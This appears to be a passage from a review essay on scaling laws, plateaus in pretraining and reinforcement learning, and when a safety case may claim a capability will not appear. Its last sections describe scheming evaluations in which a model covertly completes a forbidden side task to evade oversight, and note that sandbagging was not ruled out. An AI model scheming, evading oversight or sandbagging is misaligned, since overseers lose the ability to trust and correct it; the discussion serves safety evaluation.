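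loss = E + (A + B/k^α) / N^α

The runs then determine only the sum in brackets, so any division of it between A and B fits equally well. In practice the exponents differ slightly, which helps only a little. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) works out how widely the ratio of tokens to parameters must vary and applies this test to 24 published sets of runs. Thirteen failed, but most of those missed the target by less than a factor of four, which makes the split between A and B uncertain but doesn't make the whole fit useless. The original Chinchilla runs passed comfortably, with ratios from 0.04 to 341.

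A second problem is that the law simply adds the two terms, as if the benefit of more data were the same for every model size. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found that it isn't. They propose

loss = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

which becomes the ordinary law when k = 1. On their two main datasets, k was between 0.31 and 0.45. When they predicted the 112 most expensive runs in one dataset from cheaper ones, the average error was 0.60%, compared with 2.34% for the ordinary law.

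If k is well below 1, it no longer makes sense to ask what share of the shortfall is due to size. Suppose the two terms in the brackets are equal and k = 0.4. Removing either one lowers the avoidable loss by only 24%, because 0.5^0.4 is about 0.76, while removing both eliminates it. The model is both small and undertrained, and fixing one problem increases the gain from fixing the other. On the original Chinchilla runs, k is closer to 1, so the worked example is less affected.

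The irreducible loss is even harder to determine. On one dataset, Videau and colleagues' formula lowered the estimate from 0.45 to 0.03. None of their runs came close to levelling off, so a constant floor and a slowly falling term fit about equally well. They don't conclude from the lower estimate that text is almost perfectly predictable.

Even with the formula fixed, different constants can fit the same runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published series, searched for constants that fitted at least as well as those from the standard procedure, and extended the curves to 300 times the largest training run. Depending on the series, the most optimistic and pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. The range is partly due to the standard procedure often missing the best fit. But in an artificial example,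 two fits within 1% of the best possible one differed by a factor of 75.

A scaling law with more constants does not necessarily make better predictions. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted scaling laws to the five smallest Pythia models and used them to predict the larger ones. Going from two constants to five reduced the error on the small models from 4.7% to 2.1%, but the law with three constants predicted the larger models most accurately.

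### What the size term measures

Even if researchers could determine the size term exactly, it would not be a pure capacity limit, because it is estimated from trained models rather than from the best possible weights. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) note in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* that the loss in such a law should ideally be that of the best architecture and training method for each model size and amount of data. In practice, researchers try one configuration for each combination. If a training recipe leaves a model of some size short of its potential, and more data wouldn't help, the size term includes that shortfall.

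Developers once followed a scaling law that favored model size too heavily over data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020), which presented the first influential law for language models, concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. Developers then built very large models and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues later concluded that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, using about the same amount of compute.

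Gopher was undertrained. Its size term is 0.05 and its data term is 0.13 under the refit, and the gap is larger under the 2022 constants. A scaling law can therefore give a reliable diagnosis when one term is much larger than the other. The comparison between Gopher and Chinchilla was not fully controlled, since Chinchilla also used a better optimizer and stored its weights at higher precision during training.

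Porian and colleagues found out why the two laws disagreed by starting from Kaplan and colleagues' set-up and correcting it step by step. They measured the exponent a in the rule that the best model size is proportional to (compute)^a.

| Set-up | Exponent a on one dataset |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues' | 0.84 |
| Also counting the computation in the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening warmup for small models | 0.60 |
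| Also lowering the learning rate over each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.50 |

Warmup is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises. In the original set-up, it was so long that some small models had used up their compute-optimal budget before it ended. The batches were also so large that small models took only a few hundred steps. Correcting these faults lowered the loss a lot for small models but only slightly for large ones. The original results had therefore overstated the benefit of model size because the small models were poorly trained.

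The first correction is to how parameters are counted. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) shows the effect by simulating runs from the Chinchilla law. When the simulation left out the parameters that encode tokens and covered only small models, the exponent was close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported for models in their range.

The choice of optimizer can also change the apparent effect of size. In *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, Ramani and Jain (2026) studied a simple network in which only the output weights are trainable. The loss fell as a power of network size, with an exponent of 0.12 under gradient descent and 0.31 when they calculated the best-fitting weights directly. The networks were identical, so the lower exponent was due to incomplete learning, but anyone who had tried only gradient descent would have attributed the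 higher losses to size.

In language models the effect seems to be smaller. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) compared AdamW, the usual optimizer, with Muon and a variant of Muon. All three had nearly the same exponent with respect to compute, but AdamW needed 1.55 times as much compute as Muon to reach a given loss. The optimizer also affects how a network uses its width. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026), the number of directions that a network used for rare tokens grew much faster with Muon than with AdamW, and none of the learning rates tested closed the gap.

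*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) fits the pretraining law separately for two optimizers. At one billion parameters, the fitted constants give a size term of 0.85 for AdamW and 0.69 for Muon. Some of this difference is probably an artefact of the fitting, because the fits also give different irreducible losses, 1.73 and 1.81, for the same text. The difference is therefore not direct proof that the size term depends on the recipe. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) reports that separate fits of this kind are unstable and recommends using the same exponents for every optimizer.

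### Lowering the learning rate as a test

A high learning rate can hide progress. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) explains this by comparing the loss to a river valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Random variation between batches makes the weights bounce between the sides while they slowly move downstream. Larger steps move the weights downstream faster but also make them bounce more.

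The cost of bouncing is easy to calculate for a valley with a simple shape. If the loss across the valley is ½hx² and the noise in the gradient has variance σ², a small learning rate η adds about

ησ²/4

to the average loss. Lowering η to a tenth of its value removes about 90% of this, and the loss drops quickly. Before the drop, a model with a high learning rate can look worse than one with a low rate that has moved less far downstream. If the noise grows during training, the extra bouncing can even cancel out the gains and make the curve flat.

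A developer can test a stalled model by starting from a saved copy and lowering the learning rate towards zero over a short additional run. If the loss falls, better weights existed and the plateau wasn't a capacity limit. The developer can then repeat the test from a copy saved earlier in the plateau. If the later copy reaches a lower loss than the earlier one, the model was still improving during the plateau. If both reach the same loss, continuing with the same training recipe is probably of little use, but another recipe might still work.

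The learning-rate schedule also affects comparisons between models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that performance suffers noticeably if the schedule for lowering the learning rate is more than 25% longer than the run. A model halfway through a long run therefore has a higher loss than one that finished a run of half the length on the same amount of data. Porian and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate during training reduced the loss substantially at every scale but hardly changed the best balance between model size and data.

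### Why small models slow down early

Not every slowdown disappears when the learning rate falls. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and found that improvement slows abruptly after about 5,000 steps. They call this loss deceleration. If it happens at step t_d with loss L_d, the loss at a later step T is approximately

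L_d × (t_d/T)^r

The rate r was 0.013 for the smallest model and 0.035 for the largest. After deceleration, ten times as many steps would therefore lower the loss by 3% in the smallest model and 8% in the largest. OLMo-7B, a much bigger public model, showed the same pattern with a rate of 0.053, which implies an 11% reduction.

The slowdown happens mainly because improvements on some tokens come at the expense of others. Mircea and colleagues measured how much the changes cancel out:

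cancellation = 1 − |sum of the changes in loss| / (sum of their sizes)

During deceleration, cancellation rose from 0.5 to 0.95, so the share of change that was net improvement fell from 50% to 5%. This made progress ten times slower. The typical change per token also shrank, but only by a factor of 1.5.

Small models might show more cancellation between improvements on some tokens and worse predictions on others because they lack room to predict all tokens well at once, which would be a capacity limit. Or gradient descent might be failing to find changes that help most tokens together. We can't tell from the measurements which explanation is right, because they cover only the path that training took. Mircea and colleagues suggest reducing the cancellation without enlarging the model. If that substantially lowered a small model's loss, it would show that the slowdown was at least partly due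 to incomplete learning.

One of their results does show that larger models have an advantage unrelated to capacity. After 32 steps, the loss of the 37-million-parameter model was already 0.76 below that of the 14-million-parameter model. By step 8,192, the gap had narrowed to 0.45. Neither model can have been near its limit after 32 steps, so the larger one must have been learning faster.

The output layer is a stronger candidate for a capacity limit. A model computes its scores for all possible tokens from one internal vector. If the vector has 500 numbers, the scores can vary in only 500 independent ways, which may be too few to match the probabilities in real text. *Why do small language models underperform?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) links this bottleneck to a drop in performance late in training, followed by a plateau, in models whose vectors have fewer than 1,000 numbers.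 Although the bottleneck is a real limit, the drop can't be one, because the same model had better weights earlier in training.

### Smooth loss and sudden gains

Even a perfect forecast of the loss wouldn't show when a model will acquire a particular skill. The loss averages over all kinds of text, and one skill may affect very few tokens. A model could learn to multiply without any visible change in the average.

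Performance on a single task can also change direction. Caballero and colleagues proposed broken scaling laws for such cases in 2023. With one break, a curve in x (which can be compute, data or training steps) has the form

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Far below the break at d, the last factor is almost exactly 1 and the curve follows an ordinary power law with exponent c₀. Far above it, the exponent is c₀ + c₁. If every measured model lies well below d, the measurements contain no information about c₁ or d. So an excellent fit to small models doesn't rule out a sudden change at a larger scale.

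Researchers disagree about how many sudden gains are real. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, on which models performed near chance until they reached a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric can create such jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each token is right independently with probability p, the score is p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. A metric that gives credit for each token would show steady progress.

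This explains some jumps but not all. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes that better metrics reduce the irregularities without eliminating them. Partial credit showed no progress in the small transformer that stalled on multiplication, because its accuracy on single digits was also flat. A strict metric may be the right one if a task is useful only when every step succeeds. In practice, partial credit is useful because it sometimes gives earlier warning.

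### How accurate are forecasts of single tasks?

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had related task performance to pretraining loss. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the rest, performance was noisy, showed no trend, got worse with scale, changed direction or improved suddenly.

The pattern for a given task also depended on the experiment. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to show no trend in one study because the models' losses were too similar, but the improvement was easier to see over a wider range of losses. Flat accuracy across several small models may therefore mean only that their losses don't differ enough to show a trend.

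Forecasts work better under controlled conditions. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that models trained on the same data to the same pretraining loss have similar abilities, even if their sizes and architectures differ. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple power law in such settings, but that training after pretraining can greatly change performance on tasks. Reinforcement learning, for instance, has its own curves, which level off at points that a pretraining law doesn't predict.

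Learned forecasts can be more accurate than fixed formulas. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped formula. These are good results for ordinary benchmarks, but an average over many tasks can hide a large error on a single task that suddenly improves.

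*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) addresses the harder case in which small models score zero. It adds hints to the questions until small models can answer some of them, measures how accuracy depends on both compute and the amount of help, and extrapolates to larger models without hints. This can reveal differences between models that all score zero on the original test. The main experiments leave out benchmarks on which even the largest model scored zero without hints, because predicting another zero would be trivial. These experiments therefore test whether the method can predict skills that larger models in the series already have, but not skills that no model has yet shown.

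## Does a flat reinforcement-learning curve mark the model's ceiling?

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces whatever worked. The success rate often rises and then levels off. This plateau is harder to interpret than one in pretraining because the model produces its own training examples. Training can't reinforce an approach the model never tries, even if the architecture could carry it out.

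Most of the research uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with a known result or coding tasks with tests. For each problem, the model samples several attempts, usually with a chain of thought. The program gives each correct attempt a reward of 1 and each incorrect attempt a reward of 0. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

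### Why learning stalls when every attempt fails

GRPO, a widely used training method, compares attempts at the same problem with each other. It gives each attempt a weight:

weight = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one attempt in a group of 16 succeeds, its weight is almost 4 and the weight of each failure is about −0.25, so training pushes strongly towards the rare success. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so every weight is zero (a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero) and the problem contributes nothing to the gradient. The same is true if all 16 succeed.

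A very low success rate produces almost the same curve as a success rate of zero. With 48 problems per step and 16 attempts at each, the model makes 768 attempts per step. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, only about one step in 13 contains a success. If one in a million succeeds, it's about one step in 1,300, and many training runs are shorter than that. A curve that stays at zero therefore doesn't show whether the model lacks the capacity for the task or hasn't yet produced a correct solution.

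### A curve that levels off

When some attempts do succeed, the plateau comes later and at a higher level. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the whole rise with one formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the success rate on new problems after an amount of compute C. The formula has four parameters:

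- R₀, the success rate before reinforcement learning
- A, the asymptote
- C_mid, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain
- B, an exponent that sets how steeply the curve rises

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mainly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on math problems. Every 100 steps, they measured the success rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. For their longest run, they fitted the curve to the results up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

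The forecast is useful for planning, but it's a weaker test of the asymptote than it seems. The fitted values were A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. With these values, the formula puts the model at 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The forecast therefore covered only about 5% of the gain, and the curve was already flattening by then.

The asymptote also depends on the choice of formula. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same run's results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and got an asymptote of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves everything. Leaving out the results before 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the asymptote to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer it for this run. But the two formulas are nearly identical once C is far above C_mid, so a developer with only early results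 must rely on the part of the curve where they differ.

### Two curves that separate late

Even if the S-shaped formula is exactly right, early results may not determine its asymptote. Suppose two models both start with a success rate of 0.2. The first has an asymptote of 0.60, an exponent of 1 and a midpoint of 10. The second has an asymptote of 0.80, an exponent of 0.861 and a midpoint of 22.4.

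| Compute | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.329 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 100 | 0.564 | 0.670 |
| 1,000 | 0.596 | 0.778 |

Between 2 and 10 units of compute, the curves never differ by more than about 0.004. On a test with 1,000 problems and 16 attempts at each, sampling noise can be about as large. A developer who stopped at 10 units couldn't tell the models apart, although the second has twice as much improvement left as the first.

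The same problem occurs in real training runs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, on math problems alone and on a mixture of math and coding. They fitted the first 200 steps with both the S-shaped curve and a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which never levels off. Both fitted very well. When training continued to step 350, the math-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run bent towards a plateau. The researchers warn that fitted asymptotes don't establish long-run ceilings.

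One run by Cheng and colleagues shows that the fitted asymptote can depend heavily on how compute is measured. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the model trained on the mixture scored 36.7% at step 200. Its fitted asymptote was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps, so the estimated remaining gain was either about 12 percentage points or about 1.

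Shen, Li and colleagues came to a similar conclusion in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026). They trained small transformers on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, and found that the ceiling can't be identified reliably unless some runs are long enough to reach saturation. Of the four model sizes in their main comparison, only the smallest, with 20 million parameters, reached saturation. They estimate that the larger models would have needed roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning to do so.

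### Ceilings that depend on the training

A plateau may be due to the training recipe even when a long run has clearly reached it. During reinforcement learning, one program generates the model's attempts and another computes the weight updates. The two programs round numbers slightly differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The weight updates depend on the ratio of these probabilities, so the mismatch distorts the updates. Khatri and colleagues reduced the mismatch by using 32-bit numbers in the model's output layer in both programs. This raised the fitted asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61, much more than the 0.02 they allow for variation between repeated runs.

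This strongly suggests that 0.52 was the ceiling of the recipe and not of the model. The precision fix does change the model slightly, because the output layer also runs at higher precision when the model answers. But the model can do much better than 0.52 without that change. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time. Without the precision fix, the 8-billion-parameter model still reached about the same asymptote. The earlier shortfall was therefore due to incomplete learning.

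Other changes to training also raised the ceiling. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised the fitted asymptote from 0.610 to 0.645. So did allowing about 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000, although this also gives the model more steps of computation when it answers. In both cases the model learned more slowly at first with the larger setting, so someone who compared recipes only in short runs could easily choose one that levels off at a lower score.

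The ceiling also depends on the model's weights at the start of reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on ten versions of their 20-million-parameter chess model that had received different amounts of pretraining. The fitted ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47 and were generally higher for models with lower pretraining loss. All ten had the same architecture, so the plateau near 0.12 can't be a capacity limit. More of the same reinforcement learning probably wouldn't help that model much, but more pretraining probably would.

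### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Some researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more consistent at what it could already do occasionally. If so, the problems that the starting model can solve now and then would mark the ceiling. To measure this, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k sampled attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

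1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of ten problems. Training raises this to 60% on six of them and lowers it to zero on the other four. The average score on a single attempt, pass@1, rises from 5% to 36%. But pass@100 falls from 99% to 60%, because the model can no longer solve four of the problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern across math, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few, but their starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training while pass@256 fell. Six reinforcement-learning methods gave similar results. Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning of this kind doesn't produce reasoning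 beyond what the starting model can already do.

They also provide the best evidence that any such limit lies in the training rather than the architecture. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on written solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, outperformed its starting model at every number of attempts. Reinforcement learning on the same starting model did not achieve this. Learning from a teacher therefore worked as a rescue experiment, because it improved performance without changing the architecture.

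Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. Answers in AIME, a math competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind some of the rare successes. Among the hardest grade-school math problems that the starting model had solved, 24 of the 25 they checked had at least one correct chain of thought. Guessing is less of a concern in coding, because a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

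The main reply to Yue and colleagues is that the training was too short, and they had left open whether more training would change their result. ProRL (Mingjie Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, the model found solution strategies that its starting model lacked. The gains came on tasks where the starting model did poorly, including puzzles about letters arranged on a grid. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also disagrees with Yue and colleagues.

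Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in one set of experiments. The table shows some of their results after 200 steps of training on math problems. BoxNet is a planning task in which the model moves boxes to their targets.

| Model and test | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
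| Qwen3-14B, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

The AIME changes are too small to support either side. Each test has only 30 problems, and the fall on AIME 2024 came from two problems, one of which the starting model had solved three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. The BoxNet gains are more convincing because there were 100 puzzles and a correct plan is hard to guess. On one puzzle, Gemma failed all 1,024 attempts before training and succeeded in 749 afterwards.

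Training can also remove an ability. One coding problem asked for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a long list of numbers. Before training on math and coding, Qwen3-14B solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. Afterward, it never succeeded because every program it wrote was too slow. The model had the capacity for this problem, since its earlier weights could solve it.

A gain in pass@1024 doesn't prove that the model learned a new strategy. A model that solves a puzzle once in 10,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Raising the rate to one in 100 makes success nearly certain, even if the model uses a strategy it already had. Cheng and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that changing how often a model selects each of its existing strategies can raise or lower pass@k.

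They also looked for new strategies directly, sorting 16 solutions to each of 240 problems by method. After training, 12.7% of solutions used a method absent from the starting model's 16 solutions to the same problem. This is weak evidence of novelty, because a method the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

Shen and colleagues studied chess, where they could estimate the model's probability for every legal move instead of relying on a sample of moves. On easy puzzles, training mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% into the model's top three, but it also often strengthened wrong moves. A move with a probability just under 5% is hardly new to the model, so this result fits a middle position better than either extreme.

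Part of the dispute is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text a nonzero probability, so in a strict sense it can already produce any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that enough random attempts would eventually produce any correct answer, but they rely on their starting models having succeeded within a realistic number of attempts. The number of attempts is what matters for forecasting. Gemma's failure to solve the BoxNet puzzle in 1,024 attempts would have been a poor guide to what it could do after more training.

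### Sudden learning after no successes

The clearest evidence that reinforcement learning can get past an initial success rate of zero comes from an artificial programming task. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced a small programming language based on Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept a robot only if its colored tape contained a certain pattern. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress because there were no successes to reinforce.

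Sun and colleagues then changed the reward for a warm-up period, scoring each program by the share of tests it passed. Failed programs could now receive different scores, which gave training a gradient to follow. The partial score stopped improving after about 100 steps, and almost no program passed every test. But when they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

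Only the training had changed, so incomplete learning caused the original stall at zero. Sun and colleagues call the jump grokking, although in ordinary grokking a model fits its training problems before the jump, which this model had not done.

A curve fitted before the jump would not have predicted it, because the results up to then would fit a curve with an asymptote near zero just as well as one that rises later. The S-shaped formula can describe such a jump afterwards. For example, with a midpoint of 450 steps and an exponent of 20, a model makes 0.03% of its gain by step 300 and 99.7% by step 600. An average over many kinds of problem could also hide the jump, as Sun and colleagues point out.

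Sometimes, instead of the warm-up, the model trained on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families that were about equally difficult. It mastered the target puzzles after training on the family that involved matching repeated color patterns, but its success rate stayed low after the one that involved reading colors as binary numbers. Intermediate difficulty alone was not enough, probably because only the pattern-matching family taught a skill that the target puzzles needed.

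The warm-up failed on a harder family of puzzles. The partial score rose slightly, then levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution. Sun and colleagues suggest that success depends on the model's capacity and the difficulty of the task. Their experiment can't separate the two, because the model might still have succeeded with a different warm-up, related practice puzzles, or solutions from a stronger model. Training the same 4-billion-parameter model on correct solutions to the harder puzzles, then testing it on new ones, would better test its capacity.

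## When may a safety case say that a capability will not appear?

Nobody knows whether different training would have taught Qwen3-4B to solve the harder puzzles in Manufactoria, a computer game. The same uncertainty matters far more for a developer who wants to release a model on the grounds that it cannot plan a cyberattack, and who may have to convince a regulator.

The developer can make the argument in a safety case. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, define this as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe if deployed in a particular setting. "Unlikely" means that the estimated probability over a stated period, the deployment window, is below an acceptable threshold such as 0.1%. The part of the case which claims that a system could not do the harm even if it tried is an inability argument. Clymer and colleagues break the standard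 version into six premises:

- A red team, a group that plays the attacker, has identified ways in which users or the system itself could cause the harm.
- A system that fails certain proxy tasks could not carry out any of these plans.
- The system fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training aimed at those tasks.
- Fine-tuning reliably brings out the abilities that the tasks require.
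- The system will remain unable to do the tasks throughout the deployment window, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
- The red team is nearly as good at finding harmful strategies as the users and the system are.

In 2024, Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model is unable to carry out cyberattacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the template as separating claims, arguments and evidence. The claim might be that a model cannot break into a company's network, the evidence would be its test results, and the argument would explain why those results support the claim. Lee and colleagues point out that older industries could rely much more on design. An aircraft manufacturer specifies in advance what each component does, whereas AI developers discover many of a model's capabilities only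 after training it.

### Three claims about inability

"The model cannot do this" can mean at least three things:

- The current claim: this model cannot do the task with its present weights and tools.
- The modification claim: this model could not do the task even after more training, fine-tuning or better tools.
- The successor claim: later models of the same kind could not do the task.

Tests can support the current claim directly. The developer has to prompt the model well, give it the same tools and room for written reasoning that it will have in deployment, and make enough attempts. Suppose a model fails n independent attempts at a task. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true success rate p could be as high as the value for which

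(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 3/n, so after 1,000 failures the rate could still be 0.3%. At that rate, another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. A thousand failures may therefore be reassuring about an attack that someone can try only once, but not about one that a program can repeat thousands of times.

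The modification claim concerns weight settings the model doesn't have yet. Proof of a capacity limit would settle it, and a storage limit occasionally provides that proof. A model with ten million 16-bit weights can hold at most 20 megabytes, so no training could make it reproduce a gigabyte of random data. But few harmful tasks need that much memorized information, and a search tool can supply what the weights lack, so most of the evidence will come from failed attempts to teach the model the task.

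Developers can narrow the modification claim by limiting who can change the model. Clymer and colleagues treat statements such as "the weights are secure" as assumptions the developer must justify separately. A developer who publishes the weights can no longer make that assumption.

The successor claim covers models that nobody has trained, so it needs either a limit that applies to every size, architecture and training method the developer might use, or a very good forecast. A recent test shows how quickly such a claim can fail. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Zero Energy, a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in, as its hardest test of hacking ability. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run. AISI had switched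 off the models' cyber safeguards, which is appropriate when testing for inability. It had expected the test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", as Shanklin reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

The current claim about GPT-5.6 Sol had good support. The successor claim would have been wrong, whether GPT-5.6 Sol lacked the capacity or only the training. The modification claim remains open. The newer models may differ in architecture as well as training, so their success doesn't show what GPT-5.6 Sol could have learned.

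### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, which means knowingly and covertly pursuing an aim that the developer did not intend. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, tested models for two abilities that they consider prerequisites. Stealth is the ability to get around oversight without detection, and situational awareness is the ability to reason about oneself and one's surroundings. The argument has two steps:

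1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a top human and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks one or the other.

In the stealth tests, a model had to complete a forbidden side task alongside its main task without getting caught. In one test, it worked as a personal assistant and had to make the user miss an important meeting. *Evaluating and monitoring for AI scheming*, a post by the DeepMind researchers, reports that models failed most of the tests for both abilities. It concludes that these models could not cause severe harm by scheming in real deployment, even if they were misaligned.

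One missing ability is enough for the argument to work, so it fails only if the findings on stealth and situational awareness are both wrong. If each finding had a 10% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance that both were wrong would be 1%. That chance might be close to 10% if one flaw in the testing, such as poor prompting, affected both findings.

The researchers presented their conclusion as temporary. They wrote that the case would need regular reassessment and that they expected it to stop holding for future models.

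In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Its six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument and some of its weaknesses unusually clearly. They judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or intended it only as research.

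Barrett and colleagues' main finding is that the evidence supports a narrower claim than DeepMind made. They judged that the stealth tests give moderate support to the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They reached the same verdict on situational awareness. The situational-awareness tests cover a narrow range of behavior, the stealth tests overlap more than one would expect from their number, and a deployed model may have tools and accumulated context that the tested one did not. They also note that DeepMind did not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

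The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires top human-level stealth, and gave two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

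The Knight Capital example doesn't meet the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The CrowdStrike failure does, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming model could pick out a change that would get past oversight. But DeepMind's premise assumes that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people, and the CrowdStrike failure shows that a single bad change can get through without any skill at deception.

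Barrett and colleagues' most relevant criticism for stalled models is that they found no justification for how long the safety case should remain valid. According to the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models developed before the next regular test will also stay below the corresponding danger level. The reviewers point out that the developer is actively trying to improve situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth, because they also make a product more useful. They recommend that the case state what observed behavior would make it invalid.

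### Fine-tuning as a test of hidden ability

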